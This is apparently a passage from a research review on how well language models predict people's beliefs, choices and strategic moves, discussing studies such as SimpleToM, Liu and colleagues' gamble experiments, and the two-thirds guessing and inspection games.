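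Gu and colleagues defend using only unaware characters by arguing that when a character knows the truth, a model can answer correctly from the facts alone, without considering her beliefs. That is true of a single story, but pairing each story with one in which Mary opens the can and sees the mould would expose a model that always answers "no". Kosinski used controls of this kind for false-belief stories.

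The behaviour errors are also limited evidence of a bias in one direction, because the characters are always unaware and the only possible mistake is to treat them as aware. With Ullman's transparent containers, the only possible mistake was to treat an aware character as unaware. GPT-4 made both mistakes, so it is hard to argue that it simply has a bias towards reality or towards ignorance.

The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous. Buying mouldy crisps is reasonable given what Mary knew, but it is still a bad purchase. In one answer, Claude judged an action unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue", which sounds more like a different standard than a failure to notice her ignorance. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with three strong models, and none scored above 30%, so the ambiguity may not explain much. The behaviour question is better evidence because it doesn't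 depend on what "reasonable" means.

People answered all three kinds of question about equally well, and their accuracy dropped much less than the models' did. This comparison used only 50 of the stories. Gu and colleagues had kept a story only if three annotators all agreed that the character wouldn't know the key fact and that her likely action depended on not knowing it. About two thirds of the original 3,600 stories failed this check, so people were bound to do fairly well on the rest. But the selection doesn't explain why GPT-5 did so much worse on its predictions than on the awareness question.

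### Consistency and action

A model with a working theory of how minds produce behaviour should give consistent answers. If it infers from Ben's walk to the bakery that he wants bread, it should also predict that he will go to the bakery if he wants bread. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of consistency. They required GPT-4o's theory to be coherent, abstract and consistent, but not to resemble the human one.

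GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also didn't fit well with the mental states it inferred from their actions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a theory of mind.

Their conclusion seems too strong if it rests on consistency alone. Keysar's participants knew what the director couldn't see but acted as if she could, and few psychologists would say they lacked a theory of mind. Someone may answer inconsistently because they apply a sound theory unreliably. GPT-4o's failure on the equivalent task is stronger evidence for the conclusion, since an abstract theory should carry over to a problem with the same structure. But people also find some versions of a logical problem much harder than others.

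Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict someone's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to that behaviour. A model might correctly predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock again and still not play paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted their partners' behaviour well but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partners followed extremely simple rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between knowing and doing.

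Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind tests for models are broken because they measure only prediction. Researchers borrowed these tests from psychology, where it is safer to assume that someone who makes a prediction will also act on it, though the director task shows that people don't always do so. The argument matters more when a model will negotiate or work with others than when it will only make forecasts.

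*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests models with a game in which they are never asked what anyone believes. The model plays one of several characters in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. People put objects into the containers, move them and go in and out. At the end, the model learns which character will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before the character answers, the model can tell someone what is in the container or ask someone, with a half-point penalty for either, or it can pass without a penalty.

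Suppose the model's teammate saw a ball go into the box and left before someone replaced it with a banana. If she has to name what is in the box, the team earns half a point if the model tells her and nothing if it passes. If she never left the room, passing earns a full point and telling her earns only half. If an opponent has to answer, telling him the truth loses the model's team points and helps the other side. The best move therefore depends on what the other character knows and which side they are on.

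Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited through channels for AI alignment researchers. The people did well on all the tasks. When the models had to choose a move without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models matched people in judging what others knew and whose side they were on.

Without reasoning, models tended to tell the other character what was in the container, even when that character was an opponent or a teammate who already knew. Reasoning helped models most in avoiding this mistake. With reasoning, the best models got nearly everything right, and even older models did well when they had to judge what others knew. Reasoning also made models more likely to lie to opponents.

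Without reasoning, no model could reliably tell that it lacked knowledge itself. In these scenarios, the model leaves the room while others stay behind, so its information may be out of date and it should ask its teammate. People found this about as easy as judging what a teammate knew. However, the text describes what an absent teammate missed, whereas an absent model has to consider that something may have happened that the text doesn't mention. Models may therefore struggle more with undescribed events than with recognizing their own ignorance.

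The game includes no questions about beliefs, so a wrong move doesn't show whether a model misjudged what someone knew or judged it correctly and then ignored that judgment. The cases where a model told someone something unnecessarily suggest that ignoring correct judgments is at least part of the problem.

### Whether people and models fail for the same reason

Psychologists usually attribute people's failure to use beliefs they have inferred to effort and habit. Two people in a conversation can see most of the same things, so relying on one's own view is quick and generally works. Setting that view aside takes working memory, and people often don't make the effort.

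The same kind of help works for people and models. Students told to consider the director's perspective were still wrong 56% of the time, and telling GPT-4o to consider everyone's mental state didn't help it either. Showing the students how her perspective determined which torch she meant removed most of their errors, and telling GPT-4o to think about what each person was aware of removed most of its errors too. Both had the ability but needed help to use it. This is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems, because pointing out a missing step will help almost anyone who can perform it, whatever their reason for skipping it.

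Effort in the human sense doesn't explain the models' errors well. A model that answers without reasoning does roughly the same amount of computation for every word it produces, so it can't save effort on a harder question. Reasoning models can do more computation, but that doesn't always help. For example, raising o1's reasoning effort improved its accuracy at predicting behaviour in *SimpleToM* only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

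In Ackerman's game, by contrast, reasoning made a large difference. The models and tasks differ, but one likely reason is that the model has to decide whether to inform someone, which makes it obvious that knowledge matters. Nothing in the story about Mary draws attention to her knowledge, so a model can reason about the mould for a long time without considering what she knows.

Limited capacity may be a closer parallel than effort. When Ackerman added events to some scenarios that changed what characters knew, models did worse. Adding the same number of irrelevant events had little consistent effect on models that answered without reasoning. Ackerman suggests that the models hold others' beliefs in something like working memory. But each change of belief may also be another chance to make a mistake, which would produce the same result without any limit on memory. One test would be to give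 people the same scenarios while they memorise a number, to see whether similar changes also cause trouble for people.

Models might also have a bias of their own, learned from their training text. A writer who mentions a snake in a toolbox usually means someone to find it, so a model that continues stories well might predict that the neighbour will react to it. Zhang and Shapira and colleagues offer similar explanations for other errors. If this is the cause, GPT-4o should do better when it gets the same facts in a form that doesn't resemble a story, such as a shop's inspection record and a list of Mary's movements. The change should have less effect on people's tendency to rely on their own view.

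Models may fail to use a person's belief because they haven't inferred it. Keysar's participants had hidden the object themselves, so they knew that the director hadn't seen it, but they didn't apply that knowledge. GPT-5 recognises that Mary is unaware when asked about it, but may not work this out when asked what she will do.

The methods Prakash and colleagues used on false-belief stories could settle this for open models. Researchers could look for the internal signal a model uses to represent Mary's ignorance, then check whether it is present when the model wrongly predicts that she will report the mould. If the signal is present but doesn't affect the answer, the model has the same kind of problem as Keysar's participants. If it is missing, and adding it corrects the prediction, the model never inferred that Mary didn't know about the mould.

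People do well on the *SimpleToM* stories when they have time, but an experiment could also test whether they still do well when they have to answer quickly or while doing something else. If they then predicted that Mary would report the mould, and made such errors on the same stories as the models, a shared cause would become much more plausible. If they slowed down but still answered correctly, or failed on different stories, the resemblance between the two gaps would probably be superficial.

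## Predicting choices and inferring preferences

In most of the stories so far, the character's goal was obvious. Vicki wanted her violin, and the hard part was working out where she believed it was. In other situations, everyone knows the facts but not what a person wants or how she will choose. Forward prediction means predicting a choice from known preferences and beliefs. Inverse inference means working out preferences or beliefs from a choice someone has already made. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested five models on both. They conclude that the models overestimate how rational people are, and that people make the same mistake about each other.

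### Predicting which gamble people will take

The expected value of a gamble is its average payout over many repetitions. To calculate it, multiply each possible payout $x_i$ by its probability $p_i$ and add up the results:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Many people would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of winning $100, even though the gamble's expected value, or average payout, is $50. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that people depart from expected value in a regular pattern. They avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely, but accept it for a small chance of a large prize. With losses they do the opposite, gambling to escape a likely loss and paying to avoid a small chance of a large one.

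Liu and colleagues took their human data from choices13k, a set of 13,006 problems with two gambles each that Joshua Peterson and others published in 2021. At least 15 people answered each problem, and each of them answered it five times. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave people feedback. They asked the models which gamble a person would choose, and had them answer either immediately or after reasoning step by step. These are the correlations when the models reasoned first:

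| | With the higher expected value | With people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | |

The error figures that the paper gives alongside these correlations imply that GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems, while a majority of participants chose that gamble in only about 74%. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o both followed expected value much more closely than Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did, but GPT-4-Turbo predicted people's choices only slightly better than Llama 3, and GPT-4o about equally well.

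When GPT-4-Turbo answered immediately, its predictions were less rational but not more accurate. Their correlation with expected value fell from 0.93 to 0.41, and their correlation with people's choices fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these quick answers to find which assumptions about people best explained them. The answers seemed to reflect the fact that an extra dollar matters less to someone already winning a lot. But they mostly treated people as using the stated probabilities without distorting them, and in a minority of cases they ignored the probabilities altogether.

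The researchers also had the models choose for themselves. GPT-4o's own choices, after reasoning, correlated 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as its predictions of other people's choices. It apparently made little distinction between what it would do and what a person would do, which psychologists would call false consensus in a person.

Asking GPT-4o what share of people would choose each gamble helped a little. Its predictions' correlation with expected value fell to 0.85, and their average squared error against people's choices fell from 0.16 to 0.13, probably because the model could express uncertainty with a share but not with a single choice. The predictions' correlation with people's choices didn't improve.

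Oddly, when GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted people's choices better if the prompt described the chooser as a monkey. When the prompt described a man or woman of a given age, its predictions correlated at least 0.96 with expected value and between 0.53 and 0.55 with people's choices. When the prompt described a monkey, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87 and the correlation with people's choices rose to 0.63. Random mistakes would have made the predictions fit people's choices worse, so the mistakes GPT-4o expected of a monkey must have resembled the ones people make. It had some useful knowledge of the mistakes choosers make but didn't apply it to people, much as GPT-5 recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould but often predicted that she would report it. The monkey prompt didn't improve the predictions when GPT-4o answered without reasoning first.

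### Inferring what someone likes from what they chose

Suppose someone chooses a bag with one black candy over a bag with a red candy and a blue one. She probably likes black candy a lot. The evidence would be weaker if she had turned down only a red candy, and if there had been only one bag, taking it would be no evidence of what she likes.

Psychologists usually model this kind of inference in two steps. They begin with a rule for how people choose, the softmax rule, which makes better options more likely without ruling out mistakes. If $U_j$ is the total worth of everything in option $j$, the probability of choosing that option is

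$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

They then use Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the choice $c$ to the values $u$ that the chooser places on the items:

$$P(u \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(c)}$$

Say that each candy is worth either 1 or 3 to the chooser, with equal chance, and that she takes candy X over candy A. The calculation goes like this:

1. If X is worth 3 and A is worth 1, she chooses X with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^1) = 0.88$. If both are worth 3, the probability is 0.50. We don't know what A is worth, so we take the average, 0.69.
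2. If X is worth 1, the same steps give 0.31.
3. Both values of X were equally likely at the start, so the probability that X is worth 3 is now $0.69/(0.69+0.31) = 0.69$. Before the choice it was 0.50.

A and B together are worth 2, 4 or 6. She chooses X over both with probability 0.329 if X is worth 3 and 0.093 if it is worth 1, so seeing her choose X raises the probability that it is worth 3 to 0.78.

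With unpleasant items, the order reverses. Suppose that the items are electric shocks worth −1 or −3 each, and she has to accept one of the options. Anyone would rather have one shock than two, so accepting X to avoid both A and B says little about X:

| Observed choice | Probability that candy X is worth 3 | Probability that shock X is the milder kind |
|---|---|---|
| X over A | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| X over A and B together | 0.78 | 0.57 |

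In 2017, Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp tested whether people reason in this way. They showed participants 47 choices, each with one to five options, and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for an item, X. One group of about 40 people saw candies and another saw shocks. The researchers compared these rankings with two versions of the Bayesian model. The first used the average value of X given the choice, and the second used the probability that X is worth more than every other item. For candies, both versions correlated 0.98 with people's rankings. For shocks, the first correlated 0.90 and the second 0.93.

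Liu and colleagues gave the same 47 choices to the models. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't rank them all at once, so the researchers had each model compare every possible pair, 1,081 in all, and built a ranking from the results. They shuffled the colours, the options and the order of the choices, which makes it unlikely that the models were repeating results from the original paper. This is how well GPT-4o's rankings matched those of people and of the better-fitting Bayesian model:

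| | With people | With the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Candies, reasoning first | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Candies, answering immediately | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Shocks, reasoning first | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Shocks, answering immediately | 0.51 | 0.31 |

GPT-4o matched people better than it matched the Bayesian model, especially for shocks, where people's rankings fit the Bayesian model less well. GPT-4o therefore seems to have departed from that model in some of the same ways people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models and people may use some of the same shortcuts.

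### Whether people and models make the same mistake

Liu and colleagues draw on both experiments to argue that the models have learned how people think others behave rather than how people actually behave. The models predict more rational choices than people make, and people also assume that others are rational when interpreting their choices. This could also explain why models seem so lifelike in conversation, since a model that acts rationally matches how people expect others to act.

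The best evidence that people make this mistake when predicting choices comes from a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, which Liu and colleagues cite. People who took risks expected others to take risks too, but fewer than they did themselves, and people who played safe expected others to play safe less often. In both cases the predictions were too close to expected value, as GPT-4o's were.

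But no human forecasters predicted other people's choices for the 9,831 problems. People may expect others to be slightly more rational than they are, whereas GPT-4o expected them to take the better gamble almost every time. GPT-4o errs in the same direction as people, but we don't know whether its error is similar in size or whether people would misjudge the same problems. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing people a few hundred of the gambles and asking what most others chose.

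The candy experiment is weaker evidence that people and models overestimate rationality, despite the correlation of 0.97. It has no record of what the choosers really liked, so it can't show that anyone's inference was wrong. The rankings are also weak evidence of how rational people or models think the chooser is, because someone who thought people chose nearly at random could rank the choices exactly as someone who thought they chose carefully would. Suppose the chooser is far more erratic, so that every value in the softmax rule counts for only a tenth as much. Choosing X over A then raises the probability that X is worth 3 to just 0.525, and choosing it over A and B raises it to 0.527. Both choices are now very weak evidence of X's value, but their order is the same.

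The difference would show up in how confident the observer is. Anyone who mistakes this erratic chooser for a careful one will be 78% sure that she values X highly, when her choice justifies little more than 50% confidence. Such overconfidence matters for a system that learns people's goals from their behavior. A better test would be to ask people and models how sure they are, after a single choice, that the chooser likes X.

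The wording of the gambling prompts may have made the models look more naive about people than they were. In every prompt, the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to calculate the expected value. According to the prompts, participants also received a tenth of what their gamble won, and nothing if it lost. Someone who can't lose money has good reason to pick a gamble with large wins and large losses, even if its expected value is low, so some choices that count as irrational may have been sensible.

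One of the paper's appendix tables also conflicts with its main result. The table gives results for GPT-4o at different levels of randomness, and the correlation with expected value after reasoning is only about 0.54. This could be a copying mistake, because two of the figures are identical to ones in the next table, which gives the correlation with people's choices. The paper doesn't explain the conflict. The high correlations in the test with men and women of different ages support the main result.

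Liu and colleagues also conclude that the models apply one consistent view of people, both when predicting choices and when interpreting them. This is hard to reconcile with Muchovej and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's predictions of actions didn't fit well with the mental states it inferred from actions. Liu and colleagues tested prediction with gambles and inference with candies and shocks, so their results could look consistent even if GPT-4o's predictions and inferences would conflict for the same person making the same choice.

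Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models in place of participants in experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. On average, the simulated participants came closer to the best decision than real ones did. But in a forecasting task, they reacted less than people to new figures. This was an improvement in stable conditions, where people overreact, but in changing conditions, where people already react too little, the models reacted even less.

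In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini simulated survey respondents choosing between lotteries. Both models avoided risk more than the real respondents did, and the gap was wider when they were prompted in Chinese, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. Models can therefore overestimate people's caution as well as their rationality, and the language of the prompt can affect the size of the error.

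### What newer models choose for themselves

Several studies from 2026 test what newer models choose, not what they predict people would choose. These studies are relevant because GPT-4o's own choices were so similar to its predictions of people's choices. Newer models may separate the two better. In the task with Vicki's violin, for example, GPT-5 predicted that people would be less certain than it was, but it still overestimated their certainty.

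With gambles, models that reason have moved even closer to expected value. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher expected value, while people's choices correlated only 0.14. Of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most like people, at 0.42. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to the classic ones that bring out people's departures from expected value, so people look less rational in it than they would on a broader set.

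Conversational models were less rational than reasoning models, but they didn't behave much like people. They often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described gains as losses. People, like the reasoning models, changed their choices much less often. Ge and colleagues also compared open models that came in several versions, and found that training in mathematical reasoning best explained which ones followed expected value.

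Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. They gave it a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. It switched almost perfectly to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. It also showed little sign of loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning it.

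In other decisions, Qwen3-4B behaved neither rationally nor like a human. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it, but Qwen3-4B's selling prices were lower than its buying prices. Tak and colleagues suggest that training it to be helpful may have taught it not to bargain hard. It also set lower compensation for a long wait than for a short one, although the larger Qwen3-8B did not. The low selling prices, which also appeared in other reasoning models, are a good candidate for an alien error.

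The researchers then told the models to feel afraid. Fear makes people more cautious, but they still consider the odds. Models told to feel even mild fear never gambled. In their written reasoning, they treated the emotion as a premise, along the lines of "I am scared, so I should avoid risk". Such role-play shows how they represent frightened people. The models get the direction of the effect right but greatly exaggerate it. When Tak and colleagues instead added a signal for fear to Qwen3-4B's internal values, the model became more cautious but still gambled more when the odds improved.

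These results seem to conflict with Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, who found that larger and newer models give more human answers to some questions. They put 16 classic questions to 12 models, 100 times each. Six of the questions concern preferences. One of these, from Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts:

- You have received $1,000. Would you rather have another $500 for certain, or a 50% chance of another $1,000?
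- You have received $2,000. Would you rather lose $500 for certain, or have a 50% chance of losing $1,000?

Both parts offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first and gamble in the second, so their answer depends on whether the question talks about gains or losses. The other ten questions concern beliefs, such as whether someone judges a probability correctly or falls for the gambler's fallacy. The four strongest models did as follows:

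| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 3 | 5 |

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help them find the correct answer when there is one. The models may also have memorized answers from their training data, since the questions are famous and texts about them usually explain the right answer to a belief question but give the typical human answer to a preference question. Consistent with this explanation, rational answers to three of the preference questions fell by about 29% when the researchers gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid those mistakes.

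The conflict with the other studies is probably smaller than it looks. Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and required an answer format that listed the choice before the explanation, so the models probably chose without calculating first. The models in Liu and colleagues' study also followed expected value much less closely when they answered immediately.

Unlike gambles, most purchases don't come with probabilities and payoffs to multiply. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a more expensive version of everyday products, in about 140,000 trials. The prompt presented the purchase either as a treat or as a practical necessity, for instance by saying that the buyer had recently earned a small reward or had no special reason to buy.

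Every model chose the expensive version more often when the purchase was a treat, as people do, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. According to a theory by Pedro Bordalo and others, people do this because someone who sees jam as a luxury pays more attention to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues tested whether this theory explains the models' choices by gradually changing the prices and descriptions. They could test only the ten models whose answer probabilities were available, which excluded GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Price and quality both changed in importance as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type, and both changed in the opposite direction in 12%.

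The models thus made human-looking choices for mostly different reasons. Sun and colleagues didn't give their questions to people, so the human side of this comparison comes from the theory and earlier studies. If the theory is wrong about people, the difference between them and the models may be smaller.

Reasoning didn't protect the models from the influence of the prompt. The researchers tested four Qwen models with and without reasoning, and two were more susceptible with it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini were more susceptible than the largest of the four. The close match with expected value may therefore be limited to problems that a model can solve by calculation. If so, Liu and colleagues' results would be informative about how models predict people's gambles, but much less so about how they predict what people buy.

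### Training models on human choices

Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may partly cause the error, because authors and editors remove mistakes before publication. A later study makes this unlikely to be the main cause. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to what each participant did. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason.

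The base models fit people better in almost every comparison, although they had learned from the same edited text. The average difference was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it is growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5 for models trained to follow instructions. The differences were largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues think that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' finding about mathematical training.

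Telling a model about the participant hardly improved its predictions of individual responses. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, education and nationality to the transcripts, and the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02.

Training on people's actual choices works better. According to Liu and colleagues, a language model that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz trained on choices13k in 2023 predicted people's gambles about as well as specialised statistical models did. In 2025 Binz and others introduced Centaur, a language model trained on an earlier and smaller collection of transcripts. In the 2026 study, Centaur also fit people better on experiments it hadn't trained on, with a d of 0.28. That is about twice the loss from ordinary training, so a model can evidently learn more about human choices than it picks up from text.

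This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from Centaur's own developers and the new experiments were still laboratory tasks in the same transcript format. The transcripts also include each participant's earlier responses, so a model can improve its score by predicting that someone who has taken the safe option ten times in a row will take it again, without capturing why people play safe. Sun and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because they show that a model can make the same choices as people while weighing the options differently.

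Developers' usual models are also getting closer to people, but slowly. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 experiments on everyday reasoning with 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Larger and newer models gave answers more like people's. The best model's answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers to text questions, while the answers of one half of the participants could explain 93% of the variation in the other half's. The models improved much faster on tests of mathematics and programming over the same period. Binz and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they found that base models keep improving too, which can outweigh the losses from later training.

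If people really overestimate each other's rationality, a model that predicts choices perfectly would still not interpret choices as people do. Liu and colleagues therefore propose training separate models, one to match how people behave and another to match how they expect others to behave. The first would be better for simulating an insurance company's customers, and the second for predicting what a customer's husband will conclude from the policy she picks.

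## Predicting opponents in games of strategy

In a game of strategy, unlike a choice between gambles or jars of jam, a player's best move depends on what the other players do, and they are trying to predict her too. Such games measure how many steps of this reasoning people and models go through, and whether it improves their results.

### Steps of reasoning in the guessing game

In the best-known game of this kind, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they all work this out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and a third step gives 15. After $k$ steps the guess is

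$$s_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which gets closer and closer to 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing their guess, which makes this the game's Nash equilibrium.

Economists call someone who takes $k$ steps a level-$k$ player. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) sets out two standard theories of how such players think. In both, a player believes that she has thought further than everyone else. In the first, she assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below her. In the second, called cognitive hierarchy, she expects a mixture of all the lower levels. For example, if she thinks that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% take one step, she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 27.

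*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) recounts that real players usually stop after a step or two. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with undergraduates in 1995, their first guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody chose 0. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so the best guess was close to what two steps of reasoning would give. A guess of 36.7 would have been right only if the others had averaged 55. The typical student therefore guessed as if the others reasoned less than they actually did, whereas people predicting each other's gambles seem to expect each other to be more rational than they are.

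Some of the high guesses in larger groups probably come from failing to analyse the game rather than from misjudging other people. With only two players, the lower number always wins, because two thirds of the average is closer to it than to the higher one. Guessing 0 therefore can't lose, whatever the opponent does. Yet in a 2008 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Nagel, most players failed to see this, and only 10% of students and 37% of audience members at economics and psychology conferences chose 0.

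### Whether models overestimate people

Alekseenko and colleagues also gave the game to five models, and their results were behind news reports in late 2025 that ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how rational people are. They used 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments and asked each model for 50 guesses per version. The prompt described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as they did. The models got no feedback. Here are the average guesses for the larger groups with known human averages:

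| Opponents and fraction of the average | People's average | Number to aim for | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Undergraduates, half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| First-year students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
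| Game theory conference audiences, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models mostly guessed lower than people did, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. But a guess below the human average isn't necessarily a mistake, because the target is a fraction of that average. Compared with the target, the models guessed too low in 11 of the 20 cases and too high in the other nine. In the first row, GPT-4o came within 2.5 of the target, while the students' average guess missed it by 12. Against the first-year students, four of the five models guessed as if the students reasoned less than they actually did.

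The headline claim that models overestimate people fits Llama 4 best. Its guess of 2.8 makes sense only as a response to an expected undergraduate average of about 4. The other models' results don't show a general tendency to overestimate.

The prompt also makes the guesses hard to interpret. A model that has the skills of an undergraduate might try to guess as an undergraduate would, in which case the right answer in the first row is 36.7, or it might try to win, in which case it is 24.5. Asking the model separately what it expects the others to guess would have removed this ambiguity.

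All five models correctly guessed lower against more skilled opponents, but some lowered their guesses too much. Gemini guessed 24.9 against people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, and 0.4 against people with high scores. Even conference audiences average 19, so 0.4 is almost certainly too low. The models that refused every gamble when told to feel mild fear made a similar mistake, treating a tendency as if it were absolute.

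The models' errors also changed with how the game was described. When the researchers rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's guess against the undergraduates rose from 22.2 to 33.5, which amounts to one less step of reasoning. When they turned the game into a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, Llama 4's average was exactly 0 in ten of the 16 versions. People might also respond to a change of setting.

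Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models the game with three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". GPT-5's median guess was 21.8 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed 20 against humans, 9 against other AIs and 7.5 against models like itself. Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans.

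Kim interprets this as a form of self-awareness and as a sign that models consider themselves more rational than people. A simpler explanation is that the models learned about the game from text, since it is famous and discussions of it often contrast the theoretical answer of 0 with people's higher guesses. Either way, a guess of about 20 is reasonable against people. It implies an expected average of 30, which is somewhat too low for Nagel's undergraduates and about right for the first-year students. Kim's models predicted that people would reason less than AIs do, but they could still have slightly overestimated people's reasoning.

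### The inspection game

The guessing experiments gave the models one attempt. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether players can work out how an opponent plays over many rounds. The study included 2,099 model runs and 251 people.

In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The employer wants to catch shirkers without wasting inspections on someone who is working. Either side can exploit the other's habits, so both have to keep predicting what the other will do. Participants played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often they worked and estimated whether they expected it to inspect.

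The paper's equations imply that a correct choice earned 50 and a wrong one nothing, so an employee who tossed a coin would average 25 a round. Some models chose directly, while others first had to predict what the employer would do:

| | Average payoff, choosing directly | Average payoff, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
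| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

People and GPT-5 did only slightly better than a coin flip. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did much worse when they chose directly, because they almost always shirked. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds, compared with 34% for people, even though, judging by its payoff, the employer inspected nearly two thirds of the time. Continuing to shirk despite such frequent inspections is a good candidate for an alien error.

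Predicting the employer's choice first greatly improved all three models' payoffs, but apparently not because they understood the employer. Only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, while DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. DeepSeek's improved payoff of 25.1 was no better than it would have earned by flipping a coin. Asking for a prediction seems to have helped mainly by stopping the models from habitually shirking, which had made them easy to exploit.

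### Opponents who reason to different depths

The second game was rock-paper-scissors. For the models, the researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour some of the usual names. Participants faced programs that reasoned at one of three levels, for 40 rounds each. The way to beat each program is to reason one level deeper:

- A level-0 program tends to repeat its own frequent moves. If it has mostly played rock, play paper.
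- A level-1 program expects you to repeat yours. If you have mostly played rock, it will play paper, so play scissors.
- A level-2 program expects you to counter its frequent moves. If it has mostly played rock, it expects paper and will play scissors, so play rock.

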